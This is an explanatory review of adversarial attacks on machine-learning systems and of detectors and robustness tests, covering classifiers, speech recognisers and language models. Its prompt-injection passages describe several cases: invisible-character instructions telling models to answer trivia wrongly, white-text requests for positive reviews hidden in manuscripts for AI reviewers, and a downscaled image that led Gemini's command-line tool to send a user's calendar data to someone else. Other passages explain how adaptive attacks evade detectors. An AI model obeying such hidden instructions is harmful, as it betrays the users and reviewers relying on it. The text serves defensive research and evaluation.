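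cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The attack accepts a replacement only if the cosine exceeds a set minimum. This check can accept words with opposite meanings, because such words often appear in the same contexts. A film can be "good" or "bad", so the two words may have similar embeddings even though swapping them reverses the review.

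Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) examined two word-substitution attacks in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. The substitutions often changed the meaning, and 38% introduced grammatical errors. The researchers used human judgements to raise the minimum similarity required between the original and altered text, and tightened the rules on grammar. The attacks' success rate then fell by more than 70 percentage points, because most of the apparent successes had depended on substitutions that a careful reader would reject.

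A larger study also found that word-substitution attacks often obscure a text's meaning and make readers suspicious. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) surveyed 378 people, who recovered the intended meaning of about 72% of the attacked texts and 89% of the originals. The attacks therefore obscured the meaning of about a fifth of the texts that readers would otherwise have understood. Readers also judged more than 60% of the attacked texts to be computer-written, compared with 21% of the originals.

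A misspelling introduced by an attacker can pass for a typing error, unlike an odd synonym. However, a spelling checker can often correct it before the text reaches the model.

### When the person and the model receive different things

An attacker who can give the model text that the reader never sees doesn't need a convincing synonym. Computers store text as numeric codes, and the screen shows only the shapes those codes produce. Some codes produce no shape, and others produce one that looks identical to a familiar letter. Still others reverse the order of the letters around them or delete a neighbouring letter from the display.

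In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) used all four effects to attack language systems, including commercial ones. A single hidden change could markedly reduce a vulnerable model's performance, and three could break most models. The altered text can look identical to the original on screen, so these changes can be strictly imperceptible.

Invisible characters can also carry a whole message. Graves (2026), in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, tested whether language models would follow one. He placed hidden instructions in 30 trivia questions, each telling the model to give an answer different from the correct one. He used two encodings and five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, all since superseded, and graded 8,308 answers automatically. The models' compliance depended on how much help they had:

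- Without hints or tools, no model followed the hidden instruction more than 1.1% of the time.
- With a tool for running code but no hints, the rates were 0–11%.
- With the tool and an explanation of the encoding, the most susceptible model followed the instruction every time for one of the encodings.

The models with tools often wrote a short program to decode the message. The highest rates show what the models could decode when told how, but an attacker who controls only a web page or an email usually can't add that explanation to the model's main instructions. Such an attacker could expect something closer to the low rates from these five models. The rates also depended on the encoding. With tools, GPT-5.2 responded to one encoding about 70% of the time when it had a hint and almost never to the other, while Claude Opus 4 did better on the encoding that GPT-5.2 missed.

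A simpler method is to hide instructions in a document as white text on a white page or in a microscopic font. A reader can't see them, but software that extracts the text from the file treats them like any other sentence. In July 2025, *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their manuscripts. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2026) identified 18 such papers on the preprint site arXiv. Ten contained instructions to give a positive review, three to recommend acceptance and two to do both. The other three listed strengths to emphasise and trivial weaknesses to mention.

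The true number is probably higher, because Lin searched for known phrases in public versions, and authors could have removed the hidden text before posting their papers. Some people defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who break the rules by using AI. Lin doubts this, since a neutral trap would not include a request for praise.

The hidden instructions may have had little effect. Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025), in *Publish to Perish*, put one of them into two papers that a conference had rejected, then asked GPT-4o to review each paper five times with the hidden text and five times without it. The average rating rose from 8.3 to 8.7 out of 10 for one paper and stayed at 8 for the other. The model listed weaknesses in every review, although the hidden text told it not to.

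A rating of 8 leaves little room for improvement, and ten reviews per paper are too few to rule out a small effect. Other experiments show that hidden text can affect reviews. Lin cites work by Ye and colleagues in which injected content raised average scores from 5.34 to 7.99, and Collu and colleagues report that their own, stronger instructions generally succeeded on 26 rejected papers. In Lin's own test, however, hidden instructions had no effect when the person asked the model for critical comments. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) also point out in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* that such experiments show how sensitive an AI reviewer is, but not whether a conference would change its decision on a paper.

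A person and a model can be shown different images because many systems shrink a picture before the model processes it. Suppose a program reduces an image from 1,024 by 1,024 pixels to 256 by 256 by keeping one pixel from each block of 16. The small version depends on only 6.25% of the original pixels. An attacker can change just those pixels to make the small version show something else, while the large version looks much as it did because its other pixels are unchanged.

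*Adversarial Preprocessing* (Quiring, Klein and colleagues, 2020) traced the weakness to scaling methods that ignore most of the pixels. Methods that average over every pixel in a block resist the attack, because a few altered pixels then have little influence. The model may correctly recognise the picture it receives, so the attack doesn't depend on a flaw in the model.

The security firm Trail of Bits used the same mismatch against AI products in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025). It made images containing instructions that became readable only after the product shrank the image. In a demonstration, one such image led Google's Gemini command-line tool to send a user's calendar data to someone else.

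### What it helps to show people

When an attack depends on a mismatch between what people see and what the model processes, one remedy is to show people exactly what the model will process. Software can make white text readable by displaying the extracted text in black. A preview, which Trail of Bits recommended, can show what a picture looks like after shrinking. For invisible characters, the software also has to give each one a visible mark.

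Few people would check the extracted text of a 30-page manuscript, but software can. Lin proposes comparing the text extracted from the file with the text that character-recognition software reads from an image of the page. Text found only in the extracted version deserves a closer look. Graves notes that deleting every invisible character would cause problems, because emoji and the scripts of some Indian languages use them legitimately.

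Lookalike letters are harder to expose, because displaying the extracted text won't reveal that an attacker has replaced a Latin letter with an identical-looking Cyrillic one. The software would have to highlight the unusual letter or give the model the text as read from the screen. Collu and colleagues used such letters to keep keyword searches from finding their hidden instructions, but a person could still read those instructions once they were displayed.

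The same remedy can work for sound if the microphone picks up something different from what people hear. Schönherr and colleagues describe an attack by Zhang and colleagues that transmits commands as ultrasound, above 20 kHz. People can't hear it, but imperfections in the microphone convert it into a signal the recogniser can use. Playing back what the microphone recorded should make the command audible.

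A listener hears the same recording that the recogniser receives, but masked noise stays inaudible however often they replay the recording. Rereading a sentence likewise doesn't help a reader who has accepted a substituted word.

One defense against masked noise is to remove what people can't hear before the model processes the recording. In *Dompteur*, Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021) did this with the masking thresholds that attackers use, and trained Kaldi on the filtered sound. They wanted to force attackers to make changes that people would hear, but didn't expect to stop every attack.

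The psychoacoustic attack by Schönherr's group failed completely against the filtered system. Eisenhofer's group then designed an attack adapted to the filter, and it succeeded on all 50 recordings when the filter removed only what lay below the thresholds. The speech was on average 3.4 dB stronger than the noise, compared with 8.7 dB for the successful hidden attacks on ordinary Kaldi. When the thresholds were raised by 6 dB, the attack succeeded on 46 recordings, but the noise had about three times the power of the speech. When they were raised by 12 dB, it succeeded on only two.

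In a listening test with 355 people, attacks on the filtered system were easy to tell apart from clean recordings and from attacks on ordinary Kaldi. The paper's headline figure, an average noise increase of 24 dB, is less reliable because it comes from the two successful attacks at the 12 dB setting.

When the filter removed only sounds below the thresholds, Kaldi's word error rate on ordinary speech rose slightly, from 5.9% to 6.1%. When it removed sounds up to 14 dB above the thresholds, the attack failed on every recording, but the error rate rose to 7.8% because the filter was also removing audible sounds that help with recognition.

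## Can software detect what people overlook?

Detecting input changes that people can't perceive requires software. General-purpose models can be unreliable at this, as GPT-4o was with AdvPP's images, so most detectors measure one property that tends to differ between perturbed and ordinary inputs.

A detector gives each input a score and rejects those that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also causes more false alarms, where the detector rejects a clean input. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers often report the AUC, the area under the curve of detection rate against false-alarm rate. It equals the probability that a random adversarial example scores higher than a random clean input. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

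### What detectors measure

Some detectors look for unusual frequency content, such as the extra fine detail that many pixel attacks add. They use the discrete cosine transform (DCT) to separate coarse patterns from fine ones, and a small classifier then labels the mix of the two as natural or unnatural.

Other detectors use the classifier's internal activations, the numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. Photographs of dogs usually produce similar activations in the last layers. If an attack has made the network label a cat as a dog, the activations may still lie some distance from those of real dogs. One simple score is the average distance from the input's activations, z, to the k nearest ones in a set of clean images:

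s = (1/k) · Σⱼ ‖z − zⱼ‖

Some detectors estimate the density of clean activations around z. Others use the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where clean activations vary little.

A detector can also alter the input slightly and check whether the classifier's answer changes. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) lists smoothing and reducing the number of colour levels among the usual alterations. Suppose the detector reduces 256 grey levels to 8 bands of 32. A perturbation of three levels leaves about nine in ten values in their original band, so most of the perturbation disappears. An ordinary photograph should keep its label, while an adversarial example may return to the label it had before it was perturbed.

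These methods judge each input separately. A *stateful* detector also records earlier queries, because a black-box attacker may have to send thousands of nearly identical images to learn which changes help. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, describe a well-known example, Blacklight. It rounds the pixel values, cuts each image into short stretches, and stores fingerprints of some of them. If a new image shares many fingerprints with earlier ones, Blacklight raises an alarm.

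### Four attacks and three inspections

People may notice an attack that software misses, and software may detect one that people overlook. In *How stealthy is stealthy?*, Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) tested whether attacks could evade both software and people, and whether the altered images still worked after JPEG compression, which many websites apply to uploads. They compared four black-box attacks that use a model's confidence scores. Each attack had to make a ResNet152V2 classifier label photographs of cats as dogs.

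- SimBA changes individual pixel values by a fixed step.
- SimBA-DCT does the same with spatial frequencies, mainly low ones.
- Square Attack lays large squares over the image.
- ECLIPSE, the team's own attack, estimates the gradient at sampled pixels and blurs the estimate so that neighbouring pixels change together. It concentrates on the areas that matter most to a substitute model.

The compression and detection tests used an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, or about 25 grey levels, more than three times the usual 8/255. The detector was a classifier trained on DCT spectra to separate original images from altered ones, with 150 altered images per attack. In a separate survey, 127 people saw images one at a time and rated each from 0 (not altered) to 3 (very visibly altered).

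| Attack | Detector's AUC | Survived JPEG | Rated 0 or 1 by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECLIPSE | 0.50 | 18.7% | 62.6% |
| SimBA | 0.63 | 2.0% | 27.2% |
| SimBA-DCT | 0.73 | 1.3% | 82.3% |
| Square Attack | 0.96 | 15.3% | 8.9% |

Different attacks were best hidden from people and from software. People rated SimBA-DCT's images much like untouched photographs, but the detector caught 47% of them with no false alarms. ECLIPSE's images were easier for people to notice, but the detector did no better than guessing on them. Square Attack's images were poorly hidden from both people and the detector.

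The blurring in ECLIPSE explains part of this. When Panebianco's group removed it, the detector's AUC rose to 0.68 and the share of images that survived compression fell to 0.7%. However, more than half of the participants in a follow-up found the blurred version more visible than the unblurred one. Spreading a change over neighbouring pixels removes the fine detail that the detector relies on but produces larger blotches that people can see. IFAP, which shapes its noise to match the image's spectrum, might evade such a detector for a similar reason.

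The survey makes ECLIPSE look better hidden than it was in the other tests. The survey images had a perturbation budget of 0.05, half the budget used against the detector, so people never rated the stronger perturbations that the detector missed. Participants who had never heard of adversarial examples also gave higher scores to every kind of image, including untouched ones.

Panebianco and colleagues conclude that ECLIPSE succeeded in 89% of cases after compression, but that figure is the share of images for which the model's confidence in "dog" fell by less than 0.3. ECLIPSE stops as soon as this confidence passes 0.5. If compression then lowers it by 0.2, about 0.3 remains, which may not be enough for the model to choose "dog". In the table, an image counts as surviving only if the confidence fell by less than 0.05. The actual success rate is probably between 19% and 89%.

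The team tried only one type of detector, and none of the attacks took its score into account. An AUC of 0.50 shows that this detector couldn't recognise ECLIPSE, but another might. For instance, ECLIPSE needed a median of 8,125 queries per image, which would give a stateful detector plenty of evidence. The high AUC for Square Attack is also limited evidence, because an attacker who knew about the detector could have tried to evade it.

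### Attacks aimed at the detector

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten detectors from seven papers. They tested each against an attacker who was unaware of it and, where that attack failed, against one who knew exactly how it worked. Their basic attack looks for an image x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′)

The first term keeps the change small. The second falls as the classifier scores the attacker's chosen label higher relative to the other labels, and c sets the balance between the two terms.

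To evade a detector as well, Carlini and Wagner combined it with the classifier into one larger classifier that has an extra label, "adversarial". Let Z be the highest of the classifier's scores and D the detector's score, which is positive for inputs that it would reject. The extra label's score is

(D + 1) · Z

Suppose that Z is 10. If D is 0.5, the extra label scores 15, the highest score, so the input is rejected. If D is −0.5, the extra label scores only 5, so the classifier's own choice is kept. An attack that makes the combined classifier output "dog" has therefore fooled both the classifier and the detector, and the attacker can use a standard attack method to do this.

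Gong and colleagues trained a second network on adversarial examples to detect attacks. It caught 98% of attacks on MNIST when the attacker was unaware of it. The combined attack evaded it every time, and the average ℓ2 size of the perturbation rose only from 2.05 to 2.31. A detector by Metzen and colleagues, which uses activations inside the classifier, caught 99% of simple attacks such as FGSM on CIFAR-10. Against Carlini and Wagner's stronger basic attack, it caught 81%, with a 28% false alarm rate. The combined attack defeated it completely with changes still too small to see.

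Keeping the detector secret didn't help much either. Carlini and Wagner tested this on a detector by Grosse and colleagues, giving half of the training data to the attacker and half to the defender. The attacker built a substitute detector, created adversarial examples that fooled it, and used them against the real one. The attack succeeded 98% of the time, the same as without a detector, and the perturbations were only 4% larger.

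Some supposed signs of an attack turned out to be quirks of the test images. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that adversarial digits contain more of certain patterns that are very rare in genuine ones. Carlini and Wagner traced these patterns to the borders of MNIST images, where genuine pixels are nearly always exactly 0 and an attack makes some of them slightly positive. An attacker can avoid creating these patterns by leaving the borders unchanged. Carlini and Wagner found no such difference on CIFAR-10.

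A detector by Feinman and colleagues estimates how typical an image's activations are of its assigned class. On CIFAR-10, adversarial examples scored as more typical than the original photographs 80% of the time. The detector was more useful on MNIST, where evading it raised the average perturbation from 2.05 to 3.81, large enough for people to begin to notice. A detector can be worthwhile even if attackers can defeat it, as long as they have to make the attack visible to do so.

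Feinman's group had also proposed randomly switching off parts of the network and rejecting images for which its answers vary. Carlini and Wagner's first attack on this detector failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. Its uncertainty score comes from the model's probabilities, which can differ by several orders of magnitude, so no single value of the constant c worked well. They then defeated the detector with a different loss function. Had they stopped after the first attempt, they would have reported that the detector was fairly robust. The next section describes other defences that looked robust because they were tested with similarly weak attacks.

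Five of the ten detectors added no robustness against an attacker who knew about them, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

### When the attacker's two goals conflict

An attacker who wants to fool a classifier and a detector usually combines two losses:

L = L_classifier + λ · L_detector

If λ is too small, the attack produces an image that the classifier confidently gets wrong but the detector rejects. If λ is too large, the image passes the detector but is still classified correctly. A fixed λ may also work at one stage of the attack but not another, because the gradients of the two losses change in size as the image changes. The gradients can also partly oppose each other. For example, a step that moves the classifier's prediction from cat towards dog may produce more unusual activations, which raise the detector's score.

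*Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that works on one goal at a time, which avoids a fixed compromise between fooling the classifier and evading the detector. The attack takes a step against the classifier if the label is still correct, and against the detector if the label is already wrong. Before each step, it removes the part of it that would affect the other goal.

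Let a be the direction that fools the classifier fastest and b the direction that lowers the detector's score fastest. The step against the classifier is then

a − ((a · b) / (b · b)) · b

Suppose an image has only two values, with a = (3, 1) and b = (−1, 1). The product a · b is −2, so a step along a would raise the detector's score and make the attack easier to detect. Since b · b is 2, the formula gives (3, 1) + (−1, 1) = (2, 2). This direction is at right angles to b, so a small step along it leaves the detector's score almost unchanged. Its product with a is 8, so it still works against the classifier.

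In a photograph with 150,528 values, removing one direction leaves 150,527 others, so the attacker usually loses little unless the two goals are almost exactly opposed. Bryniarski's group used the method against four detectors that were among the best at the time. It reduced the accuracy of the protected classifiers to 0%, and the detectors flagged none of the images.

Defenders can train a detector on attacks aimed at it. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) describes this as a game in which the attacker changes the image to raise the detector's loss and the defender changes the detector's parameters to lower it. The approach resembles adversarial training but leaves the classifier unchanged.

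### How researchers tested detectors in 2026

Recent papers usually include an attack aimed at the detector, though some of these attacks are weak. In *GeoDetect*, Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied models such as CLIP, which represent images and captions as points in a shared space. They argue that a perturbation tends to push an image away from the region that clean images occupy. Their detector measures the image's average distance to the nearest clean images, or a related score. In tests that matched images with captions, the average-distance version had an AUC above 0.99 against ordinary attacks on two CLIP models.

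When the attack also tried to reduce the distance, the AUC for those models fell to between 0.60 and 0.74. For two other models, ALBEF and TCL, it was as low as 0.50. A version based on local intrinsic dimensionality, which measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance, often did better, with AUCs up to 0.95. But its AUC fell to 0.32 on one CLIP model and dataset, so adversarial images usually scored as less suspicious than genuine ones.

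Hasanebrahimi and colleagues nevertheless describe GeoDetect as robust, and they reached the same conclusion with an attack that alternates between the two goals. Their main test was probably too easy, because it gave the detector's score a fixed weight of 0.1 and used different clean images for comparison from those the detector used. In 5 of the 20 comparisons for the dimensionality version, the attack designed to evade the detector was easier to detect than the ordinary one. A competent attacker would have used the ordinary attack in those cases, so the higher AUC is not evidence of robustness.

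*GraphRectify* adapts an existing detector to a new classifier, and had an average AUC of 0.877 against attacks that targeted both. These attacks gave equal, fixed weights to fooling the classifier and fooling the detector. Orthogonal steps avoid this compromise, so a better attack might have lowered the AUC.

In *Learning to Verify*, published about a month later, Vashagh and Razavi-Far report worse results for a different detector. They copied the classifier and trained the copy, called the verifier, to recover the original labels of images designed to fool both networks. If the classifier labels an image "dog" and the verifier gives "dog" a low probability, the system rejects the image. They set the probability threshold to reject about 5% of clean images.

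At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, between 51% and 57% of the successful attacks on the classifier also got past the verifier, depending on the dataset and the attack. Of the attacks aimed directly at older detectors, 97–100% got through. The improvement came from training on attacks aimed at the verifier. Without it, 99.8% got through in a test on CIFAR-10. The paper's other main idea, using typical activation patterns, or "signatures", to create harder training examples, made the verifier more accurate on clean images but easier to evade.

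With an ℓ2 budget of 3.0, about 95% of attacks got past the verifier on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of house numbers. The verifier had trained only on ℓ∞ attacks, but the ℓ2 attacks could also be larger, since a perturbation within the ℓ∞ budget has an ℓ2 norm of at most 1.7 on images of 32 by 32 pixels. On STL-10, only 38% got through, perhaps because its original photographs have nine times as many pixels, so the same ℓ2 norm allows less change per pixel.

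Detection is easier when the detector can examine several images together. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares a batch of queries with a set of clean images by measuring how widely the activations spread and how much they vary when random noise is added to each image. To test whether a difference could be due to chance, the detector repeatedly pools the two sets and splits them at random. It raises an alarm if the real difference is larger than in 95% of the random splits, which limits false alarms to about 5% of clean batches.

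This approach has improved considerably since 2017, when Carlini and Wagner found that a similar test couldn't distinguish 10,000 adversarial CIFAR-10 images from clean ones. USAD flagged every batch of 10 images perturbed by PGD with a budget of 4/255. Against an attack also designed to reduce USAD's score, it still flagged 81.8% of batches of 10 and 99.8% of batches of 20.

Those batches contained only adversarial examples. With ordinary PGD and batches of 50, USAD flagged 90% of batches when 20 of the images were adversarial, but only 35% when 10 were. It is therefore unlikely to catch an attacker who submits one altered image among many genuine ones. USAD also doesn't identify which image in a flagged batch is adversarial, and it could flag a batch because of a harmless change in the kind of photographs that users upload.

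Stateful detectors have a different source of false alarms. A fixed security camera sends many similar images, which Blacklight can mistake for an attack. Lee and colleagues added a second check based on the model's confidence. Each query in an attack builds on the answers to earlier ones, so the model's confidence in the original label tends to drift, whereas its confidence on camera images varies without a trend.

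The researchers hid 50 attack queries among 5,000 unrelated photographs and 2,000 camera images, and repeated this for several images and five types of attack. Their detector found nearly all the attack queries. Its average false-alarm rate was 0% for CIFAR-10 and 6% for ImageNet, compared with 31% and 42% for Blacklight. Tuning Blacklight removed its false alarms, but it then caught only 67% of the attack queries for CIFAR-10 and 54% for ImageNet.

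Lee and colleagues also tried OARS, an attack that first probes a stateful detector to learn how much random noise will make its queries look unrelated. Against Blacklight, OARS succeeded on 35% or 55% of ImageNet photographs, depending on the black-box attack it was combined with. It never succeeded against the new detector's similarity check within 50,000 queries. This is encouraging, but the test used only 20 images from each dataset, and no successes in 20 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 17%.

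A stateful detector detects runs of similar queries, so even a perfect one would miss a transfer attack in which the attacker submits only the finished image.

### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

An attack detector, unlike a robust classifier, doesn't have to work out the correct label, but this advantage is smaller than it seems. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proved that a detector robust to perturbations of size ε can be turned into a classifier robust to perturbations of size ε/2.

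Treat the detector and the model it protects as one system, g, which either gives a label or rejects the input. Let x be a clean image with correct label y. The system is robust on x at distance ε if it meets two conditions:

- It accepts x and labels it y.
- For every image within distance ε of x, it either answers y or rejects the image.

We can build a classifier, h, that always gives a label. Given an image x̂, h first runs g. If g accepts x̂, h returns g's label. If g rejects x̂, h searches all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that g accepts, and returns the label of that image. If there is none, h returns an arbitrary label.

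Suppose that g is robust on x at distance ε and that an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to produce x̂. There are two cases.

- **g accepts x̂.** Since x̂ is within ε of x, the only label that g can give it is y, so h is correct.
- **g rejects x̂.** The search can't come up empty, because the clean image x is itself within ε/2 of x̂ and g accepts it. The search may find some other image, x′, instead. By the triangle inequality, the distance from x to x′ is at most the distance from x to x̂ plus the distance from x̂ to x′, or ε/2 + ε/2 = ε. So x′ is also within ε of x, and since g accepts it, its label must be y. Again, h is correct.

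The argument applies to every test image on which g is robust at ε, so the robust accuracy of h at ε/2 is at least the share of such images. The proof works for any distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality, including all the ℓp norms with p of at least 1. It follows the same logic as error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

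Tramèr also proved the converse. Given a classifier that is robust at ε/2, a detector can reject any image that has a differently labelled image within ε/2 of it. If this detector accepts an image x̂ within ε of x, every image within ε/2 of x̂ has the same label as x̂. This includes the point halfway between x and x̂, which is also within ε/2 of x. The robust classifier always outputs y that close to x, so the label of x̂ must be y too.

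Nobody can run the search in full. With ε/2 equal to 4/255, each value in an image can take up to nine levels, from four below to four above its current one. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, which gives up to 9³⁰⁷², or about 10²⁹³¹, images to check. A gradient method could look for an accepted image faster, but it might get stuck and miss the only ones that exist, and the guarantee requires a search that never fails.

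Even so, the result is useful for judging claims about detectors. Tramèr argues that extra computation at test time has never been known to make a classifier much more robust, and that the main limit seems to be a shortage of training data. The construction uses a lot of computation but no extra data. A claim to have built a detector that implies an implausibly robust classifier should therefore be as suspect as a claim to have built the classifier itself.

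If a detector has 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, as a paper might claim, the theorem implies a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. The best classifier known in 2021 without extra training data had about 79% at that distance. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors this way, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers much more robust than the best then available. One detector's claimed accuracy of 75% at an ℓ2 distance of 2.9 implies a classifier with 75% at 1.45, where the best classifier reached 30%. For another detector, the claimed distance on MNIST was greater than the average distance between a digit and the nearest digit of a different class, so an attacker could often replace one genuine digit with another.

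Such claims could be true, but a weak attack is a more likely explanation than an unnoticed breakthrough. Most of the papers tested their detectors only on fixed attacks, and later attacks broke several of the detectors. The two certified defences that Tramèr compared were close to what the theorem predicts. A detector had 37% certified accuracy at 8/255, and a classifier had 39% at 4/255.

The same check works for newer detectors that report error rates at a fixed threshold. A lower bound on robust accuracy is 100% minus the sum of the classifier's ordinary error rate, the false-alarm rate and the share of attacks that get through. For the verifier by Vashagh and Razavi-Far on CIFAR-10, these are about 7%, 5.5% and 57%, which leaves roughly 30% at 8/255. A classifier with 30% robust accuracy at 4/255 would not be surprising, so the claim is plausible. An AUC alone isn't enough for a useful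 calculation, and *GraphRectify* mainly reports AUC.

The theorem covers systems that process each image separately. It doesn't apply to USAD, which examines batches, or to stateful detectors, whose response to an image can depend on earlier inputs. The theorem also requires a proper measure of distance, and Tramèr notes that the usual measure for adversarial patches, the number of adjoining pixels changed, doesn't obey the triangle inequality.

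### When most alarms are false

A detector that performs well in tests may still be of little use where attacks are rare. In the test by Panebianco and colleagues, the detector classified 87% of images correctly when the altered ones came from ECLIPSE, but caught only about 1% of the attacks. Its accuracy was high because most of the images were unaltered and it classified nearly all images as unaltered.

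Suppose that a website receives a million uploads, of which 10 are attacks, and that its detector catches 95% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It will catch 9 or 10 of the attacks. It will also flag 1% of the 999,990 ordinary uploads, or about 10,000. The probability that an alarm is real is

9.5 / (9.5 + 9,999.9) ≈ 0.1%

Staff who checked every alarm would look at about a thousand harmless images for each attack. If the detector still caught 95% of attacks, its false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000 for half of the alarms to be real.

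The false-alarm rates in recent papers are mostly higher than 1%. Vashagh and Razavi-Far calibrated their verifier for a rate of 5%, which would give the same website about 50,000 false alarms. USAD would divide the uploads into 20,000 batches of 50 and raise a false alarm for about 1,000 of them. The 10 attacks would probably be in 10 different batches, each with 49 ordinary images, where USAD would have little chance of detecting them.

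The harm from a false alarm depends on the response to it. Asking a user to take another photograph is a small inconvenience, while blocking an account or sending the image to a human reviewer is a greater burden. Requiring a second detector to agree could reduce the number of alarms. If it also had a false-alarm rate of 1% and its errors were independent of the first one's, about 100 false alarms would remain. In practice, more could remain, because an unusual photograph might well trigger both detectors.

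Black-box attacks make up a larger share of uploads if every query is counted, instead of only the finished attacks. Suppose that 10 attackers use ECLIPSE and each sends its median of 8,125 queries to the website, so that 81,250 of the million uploads are attack queries. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, the detector catches about 77,000 of them and raises about 9,000 false alarms, so nearly nine in ten alarms are real. Transfer attackers who upload only the finished image would still be hidden among the 10,000 false alarms in the original example.

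## Why do defences pass robustness tests and fail later?

Many of the detectors that later attacks broke had looked effective because their developers tested them with weak attacks. Defences that try to make the classifier itself robust have a similar history.

On N test images, the true robust accuracy of a classifier f is the share that it labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget:

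R(ε) = (1/N) · #{ i : f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }

Nobody can check every δ. As *RobustBench* notes, computing this value exactly is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer, which means that nobody knows an efficient general method. A test instead runs an attack, A, which returns one perturbation for each image, and measures

R_A(ε) = (1/N) · #{ i : f(xᵢ + A(xᵢ)) = yᵢ }

The first formula covers the attack's perturbation, so every image that counts in the first formula also counts in the second. The measured score is therefore an upper bound, R(ε) ≤ R_A(ε), and the true score may be lower because another attack could succeed where this one failed.

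Combining attacks gives a tighter upper bound on robustness. Suppose one attack breaks images 1 to 4 out of ten and another breaks images 4 to 7. Each alone leaves 60% accuracy, but only three images survive both, so the combined accuracy is 30%.

The gap between the measured and the true value can be very large. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, re-tested a group of networks that vote together and whose training encourages them to disagree about the wrong labels. Its developers had reported 48% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.01. Tramèr's group used the released model unchanged and altered only the attack, one step at a time:

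| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original PGD, 10 steps of ε/10 | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| Several attempts with that attack | 0% |

Ten steps of ε/10 can move a pixel value by at most ε. PGD starts from a random point within the budget, so the opposite edge may be nearly 2ε away, too far for the original attack to reach. That probably explains much of the first drop. It may also explain why PGD did worse in the original paper than a nearly identical attack that starts from the unaltered image, a result that had made Tramèr's group suspicious. The different attack near the end of the table starts from a heavily altered image that the model already gets wrong and moves back towards the original.

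### Gradients that lead nowhere

Running a gradient-based attack for more steps doesn't help if the gradient points in a useless direction. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) calls this problem *obfuscated gradients* and describes three forms of it.

**Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong, often because the defence includes a step that isn't smooth. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, every value above 0.6 and up to 0.7 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the code the same, so the gradient is zero, even though a slightly larger change would alter the code and perhaps the label.

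The remedy is *backward pass differentiable approximation* (BPDA). Computing a gradient takes two passes through the network, a forward pass that produces the output and a backward pass that traces the loss back to the input. The attacker runs the real defence on the forward pass but substitutes a smooth approximation on the backward pass. For thermometer encoding, the substitute for digit k is min(max(x − k/10, 0), 1), which rises gradually where the real digit jumps. If the defence is a cleaning step, g, that leaves an image nearly unchanged, the attacker can simply ignore it on the backward pass:

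∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

BPDA's approximate gradient usually points in a useful direction, though the attack may need more steps. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), thermometer encoding alone had a reported robust accuracy of 50%, which BPDA reduced to 0%. With adversarial training added, BPDA reduced the figure from 80% to 30%, below the 47% that Athalye and colleagues list for adversarial training without the encoding. The network had trained against an attack that the encoding weakened, so it never learned to resist a strong one.

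**Stochastic gradients** come from defences that use randomness. One defence resized each image by a random amount and added a random border before classifying it. A gradient computed for one resizing may not suit the next. The remedy is expectation over transformations, the averaging technique that attackers also use for printed patterns:

∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] ≈ (1/n) · Σⱼ ∇ₓ f(tⱼ(x))

Here t₁ to tₙ are random draws of the transformation. The defence's developers had attacked it with a small, fixed set of resizings, which left 32.8% accuracy. They had dismissed an attack over a larger set as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues ran such an attack, and accuracy fell to 0%, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong all ten times out of ten.

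**Vanishing and exploding gradients** occur when a defence runs a network many times in a row, for instance to clean an image gradually. The gradient is a product with one factor for each run. Over 100 runs, factors of 0.9 shrink it to about 0.00003 of its size, and factors of 1.1 make it nearly 14,000 times larger. An attacker can avoid the loop by searching only among images that the cleaning wouldn't change, or skip it on the backward pass with BPDA. BPDA reduced the CIFAR-10 accuracy of PixelDefend, which used an image generator to clean pictures, from a reported 46% to 9%.

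Athalye's group examined nine uncertified defences whose papers, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018, claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The group counted six of these as completely broken, although two of the six kept 5% and 9% accuracy. It counted the seventh as partly broken, with 55% accuracy left on MNIST. The other two defences used adversarial training, and the claims made for them held up.

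Athalye and colleagues also listed five signs that a defence may be obfuscating its gradients:

- A single-step attack works better than a repeated one.
- A black-box attack works better than a white-box one.
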